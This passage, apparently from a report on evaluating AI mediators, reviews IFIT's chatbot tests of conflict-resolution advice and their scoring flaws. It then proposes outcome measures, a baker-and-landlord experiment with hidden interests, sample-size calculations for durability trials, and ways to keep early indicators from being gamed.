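A developer who has built in all these safeguards still needs to know whether the system's settlements are good. The experiments by Yang and Nyarko and by Hale and Gratch ended on the day of the deal, so they can't show whether the parties would have kept to it. The fullest test of AI in this area covers a related skill, advising people in a conflict.

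### The IFIT tests

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) is a non-governmental organisation that works on negotiation in fragile states. In June 2025, its staff asked six chatbots for help with three situations based on its own projects:

- A Jesuit priest in Michoacán, Mexico, wants to start a quiet dialogue with a local drug cartel.
- A teacher and activist in Darfur, Sudan, opposes both armies in the civil war and has never negotiated.
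- A Kurdish moderate in Aleppo, Syria, is taking part in a dialogue in a divided city.

In *AI on the Frontline*, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek v3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Mistral's Le Chat. They chose free versions because people in the field are most likely to use them. Five staff members scored the 18 replies without knowing which model had written each one, and a second team of five reviewed the mixed or borderline cases. IFIT had considered using language models to score the replies, but in pilots their scores were too generous.

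The raters judged each reply on ten dimensions. A "strong yes" earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5. A reply rated "yes" on all ten therefore scores 50 out of 100, which IFIT treats as a pass.

Five weeks later, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025), in *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, repeated the Mexican and Syrian scenarios with a paragraph of instructions pasted in first. These are the average scores on each dimension:

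| What the raters looked for | Original test | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the facts before advising | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Checks who the user is and what they want | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Puts results before ideology | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Considers alternatives to negotiation | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Admits trade-offs | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Warns about risks | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Encourages the user to see other perspectives | 4.3 | 4.1 |
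| Respects local leadership and knowledge | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Suggests supporting measures, such as legal incentives | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Proposes steps in stages | 1.9 | 4.4 |

In the original test, the models averaged 26.7, and Gemini scored highest at 37.8. Their replies were long and contained almost no questions. IFIT's *From Prompt to Peace* (2025) reports that several models' only question was whether the user wanted a draft statement or manifesto. One model advised a civic leader in a conflict zone to "stay visible, organised, and persistent" without mentioning that this could be fatal.

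A year later, IFIT gave the same three scenarios to the current versions of the six chatbots. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1 and a best score of 47.0, for ChatGPT, so again no model passed. Gemini's score dropped to 30.6. The announcement names the products but not the versions, which makes the drop hard to explain.

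Some of the overall rise may have come from newer models training on the test material. IFIT published the scenarios, the criteria and every reply in 2025, and that December it also released them as open data under the title *AI on the Frontline* (2025). If newer models did train on this material, they learned surprisingly little from it, since 37 is still a poor score.

The added instructions raise a similar doubt, because IFIT wrote them from the scoring dimensions. The higher scores show that chatbots can follow a marking scheme when given one. IFIT puts the rise at 17.3 points, but that figure compares a two-scenario average with a three-scenario average. On the two scenarios used in both tests, the rise is about 15 points, and the Mexican scenario had also changed from English to Spanish. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that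 ChatGPT and DeepSeek both passed, with 59.7 and 50.3. A table in the full study gives DeepSeek 47.1, which would be a fail.

More seriously, the scheme can penalise the behaviour it is most meant to encourage. A chatbot that answers the priest only with excellent questions about his safety and aims can score 20 points, for a "strong yes" on the first two dimensions. A chatbot that asks nothing but gets a "yes" on each of the other eight scores 40. Bussemaker and Freeman noticed this problem with two replies that asked questions first, as instructed, and then lost points on other dimensions. The raters scored only the first reply, so the advice that would have followed the priest's answers never counted. Scoring the whole conversation would fix this, but it takes longer and requires someone to play the priest.

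IFIT scored models on their advice to one person, with no second party and no agreement. A model could therefore score 100 without being able to draft a settlement that two hostile parties would keep. The test is still a useful screen, because a mediator that doesn't ask questions is unlikely to discover unstated interests. *ProMediate* comes closer to testing settlements because it simulates negotiations among several parties, but one of its main measures is how much consensus rises during the conversation, which is similar to acceptance.

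### Five measures

A fuller evaluation would follow a settlement from the signature onwards:

| Measure | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Each party preferred the deal to what it thought was the alternative | Almost nothing |
| Value under interests hidden from the system | Whether the terms serve needs that nobody stated to it | Evaluators must know the interests, which mostly limits this to role-play |
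| Satisfaction after a delay | Regret, and terms that turned out to be useless | Follow-up interviews, which some people will skip |
| Completed duties | What each party actually received | Months or years of records and inspections |
| Durability | Whether the deal survives a change in power, money or leadership | Years of waiting and hundreds of cases |

Evaluators should report each result as a share of all the disputes submitted. Suppose one system settles 90 disputes out of 100 and the parties keep 45 of the agreements, while another settles 60 and the parties keep 50. The first has the higher acceptance rate, but the second produces more agreements that the parties keep. If a third system accepted only the ten easiest disputes, the parties might keep every agreement, but it would have settled only 10 of the 100 disputes. Evaluators should also track the disputes that end without a deal,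 because the harm from leaving a dispute unsettled can range from minor, as in a quarrel between neighbours, to catastrophic, as in a war.

To measure value under hidden interests, an evaluator can calculate how much of the available gain a party received:

(value of the settlement − value of the outside option) / (value of the best settlement − value of the outside option)

In the ten-unit example, staying armed is worth 5 to the group and the best division is worth 5.48. The settlement with three units of guards, (4, 3, 3), captures 97% of the available gain, while the one with no guards, (5, 5, 0), scores −111%. The evaluator should report the percentage of the available gain for each party separately, since an average would hide one side's loss behind the other's gain.

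Duties also need weights, which each party can set at signing by dividing 100 points among the things the other side has promised. Suppose the factory's neighbours give 80 points to the filter and 10 each to a letter of apology and a public meeting. If the company only sends the letter and holds the meeting, it has completed two of its three duties but delivered 20 of the 100 points.

There is little evidence that a language model can reliably judge all of this from transcripts. Hale and Gratch compared GPT-4.1's ratings of emotion in 50 messages with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.58 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear, and an automatic judge that can't recognise fear would be little use for evaluating a disarmament deal.

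The slower measures also produce results too late to guide most decisions. Hardly anyone would still be using GPT-4o by the time a mediator built on it had five-year durability results. Developers will therefore have to rely heavily on what they can measure in weeks, and value under hidden interests seems the best such measure.

### An experiment with hidden interests

An experiment could measure whether settlements serve the parties' underlying interests by combining Yang and Nyarko's hidden role instructions with Hale and Gratch's comparison between AI and human mediators. It would also include trained mediators, a group that is only interviewed, and a follow-up session.

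Suppose one participant plays a baker and the other plays the landlord, who lives above the shop. The baker is behind on the rent, and the landlord has complained about noise. Each player has a private card with facts but no goals. According to the baker's card, the bank will finance a new oven only if the lease has three years to run. According to the landlord's card, the landlord has a daughter who works nights and sleeps until two in the afternoon. A longer lease would therefore help the baker a great deal, and afternoon deliveries would do the same for the landlord, with little burden on the other side in either case. But the players have to work this out, or the mediator has to draw it out of them. Stating the interests outright on half the cards could show how much harder it is to discover an interest than to get someone to disclose it.

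The players earn real money based on how well the final terms suit the person described on their card. A few plausible clauses should be worthless or cost a player money. For example, a plaque thanking the landlord might cost the baker a dollar and benefit nobody. A mediator that pads its drafts with such clauses would then lose points.

The researchers would randomly assign pairs to five groups:

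| Group | What the pair gets |
|---|---|
| No help | They negotiate alone by text |
| Interview only | An AI interviews each of them privately, then they negotiate alone |
| AI mediator | The AI interviews them and drafts a settlement for their interests |
| Acceptance-seeking AI | The same AI does the same, but aims only to get two yeses |
| Professional mediator | A trained person interviews them by text and drafts a settlement in the same time |

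The interview-only group is included because an interview alone can change people's attitudes, as it seems to have done in Bergen and Kraus's study of students. If the interview-only pairs are as satisfied as those with an AI mediator but earn less, the drafting improves the terms and the interview accounts for the satisfaction. Comparing the two AI mediators would show what parties lose when a mediator pursues acceptance.

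Mediators should earn a flat fee. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus only if the parties agreed, which gave the mediators a reason to push for a deal. The bonus depended on how much of the potential joint gain the parties achieved, but even the worst agreement paid the mediator more than an impasse.

A week later, the players return and the bank announces its decision on the oven. Half of the bakers also receive an offer of a cheaper shop. Each baker then decides whether to keep the agreement or leave. The payments might look like this:

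| Settlement | Baker stays | Baker leaves, no offer | Baker leaves for the cheaper shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lease extension | $2 | $3 | $6 |
| Three-year lease | $5 | $3 | $6 |
| Three-year lease and a $2 deposit | $5 | $1 | $4 |

Without the extension, the baker does better by leaving even if nothing else has changed, because the settlement missed an interest. With the three-year lease, leaving is better only if the offer arrives. With the deposit, staying is better whether or not the offer arrives. The experiment would show whether a mediator found the interest and whether it accounted for what might later tempt the baker to leave. The landlord should face a similar choice, such as whether to keep paying for a promised repair.

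Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, with 80% power, takes about 175 pairs in each, or 1,750 people across the five groups. Yang and Nyarko paid participants at most $6, so paying the same rate would cost up to $10,500. If professional mediators charge $200 an hour, 175 half-hour sessions would cost another $17,500. The total, up to $28,000, is small compared with what a company would spend on building the product.

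Some people won't come back for the second session. The researchers should decide beforehand whether to count them as having broken the agreement, and report the results both ways.

Evaluators should also write new scenarios. Yang and Nyarko adapted a Harvard teaching case from 2003, and a model may have been trained on discussions of such a case that reveal each side's secrets. Even in a new scenario, the interests are fictional, so nobody in the experiment will feel humiliated by a bad deal or afraid to go home. Hale and Gratch let participants set their own priorities, which is more natural, but those priorities shifted between the start and end of a single session.

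### Testing on past peace agreements

A developer could use history instead of the volunteers. They would give a system everything the parties knew in Northern Ireland in March 1998, ask it for a draft settlement, and compare the draft with the agreement the parties signed.

Most language models have been trained on accounts of what happened next, so a draft that specifies exactly when the IRA must begin to disarm may only reflect the years of argument that followed the real agreement. Changing the names won't help much, because a model will still match a desert peninsula that one state captured from another in June to the Sinai. Using only conflicts that began after the model's training ended avoids the problem, but leaves very few cases, none old enough to have a five-year result.

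Even a model whose training data ended in March 1998 would be hard to score. If it drafted something different from the Belfast Agreement, nobody could say whether the parties would have signed it or how long it would have lasted. The developer could reward drafts for resembling the real text, but a model that reproduced "any influence they may have" would then receive the full reward for the clause that caused so much trouble. A model that advised the parties to keep talking instead of signing could never earn a reward, because the record contains no agreement to compare with its advice.

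Past agreements are better suited to testing forecasts. A developer can give the system a signed agreement, ask which promises will stall, and compare its answers with the yearly scores in the Peace Accords Matrix. If the system gives each promise in a set a 70% chance of completion, about 70% of them should have been completed. The developer has to hold back whole peace processes for testing, because data on how Colombia handled half of its promises would make the other half easier to predict. That leaves at most 34 independent cases, and the model's training data may have covered all of them. A good result would still be only modest evidence that the system can identify fragile promises in a new draft.

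### How many agreements a durability test needs

Suppose governments agreed to a proper trial, in which chance decided whether an AI system or the usual diplomats drafted each peace agreement. About 58% of past agreements ended the violence for at least five years. To detect an improvement to 68%, the trial would need this many agreements in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

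Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two survival rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.58 and 0.68, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.2176) / 0.01 ≈ 362

The trial therefore needs about 724 agreements. The dataset behind the 58% contains 216, signed over 37 years, so at that rate it would take about 124 years to recruit enough agreements and another five to finish the trial. The trial would actually need more than 724, because several agreements often belong to one peace process and tend to succeed or fail together.

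With only 216 agreements, split evenly, the trial would have about a one in three chance of detecting the ten-point improvement. It could reliably detect only an increase to about 76% or more. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its system had "no significant effect" on durability even if the system had preserved many agreements or caused many to fail.

Ordinary disputes are far more practical to study. In the small claims courts that Wissler studied, 62% of defendants paid in full after mediation. Detecting a rise to 72% would take about 343 cases per group, which a large court could probably supply within a year. We could infer little about wars from the result, because a court can force a defendant to pay, but a system that can't improve on 62% in a small claims court shouldn't be used to draft a ceasefire.

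### Early indicators

Evaluators who can't wait five years need signs that appear within months. They could check whether the parties meet the first deadlines, and whether the parties take complaints to the agreed arbitrator or go straight to threats. They could also ask each party privately what the next step requires, and whether it would sign the same agreement again today. Differences between the two accounts of the next step seem especially useful to find, because the parties can still resolve them. Satisfaction ratings are worth including mainly when the parties have to keep working together.

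Any of these indicators can become a target. Suppose 80% of agreements last when the parties meet the first deadline and 40% when they miss it. If they meet it half the time, 60% of agreements last. A system that learns to maximise how often parties meet the first deadline will make the first duty something easy, such as naming a committee, and the parties may then meet the deadline 90% of the time. At the original rates, 76% of agreements would last, but the true figure may still be 60%, because nothing that matters to the parties has changed.

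An evaluator can make the early indicators harder to game by waiting until the parties have signed, then using the points they assigned to choose which duties to track. The developer can also keep the indicators out of training. These measures won't be enough if governments choose mediators from a published ranking, because developers will then adjust their systems until they rank higher, whether or not they train on the ranking directly. Someone also has to check every few years that the indicators still predict which agreements last.

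Keeping part of the test secret would help, but it could also hide faults in the scoring. IFIT published its scenarios, criteria and replies, so outsiders can see that its scoring penalises a chatbot for asking questions first. Evaluators could instead publish each set of scenarios after the test and write new ones for the next round, although scores would then be harder to compare from year to year.
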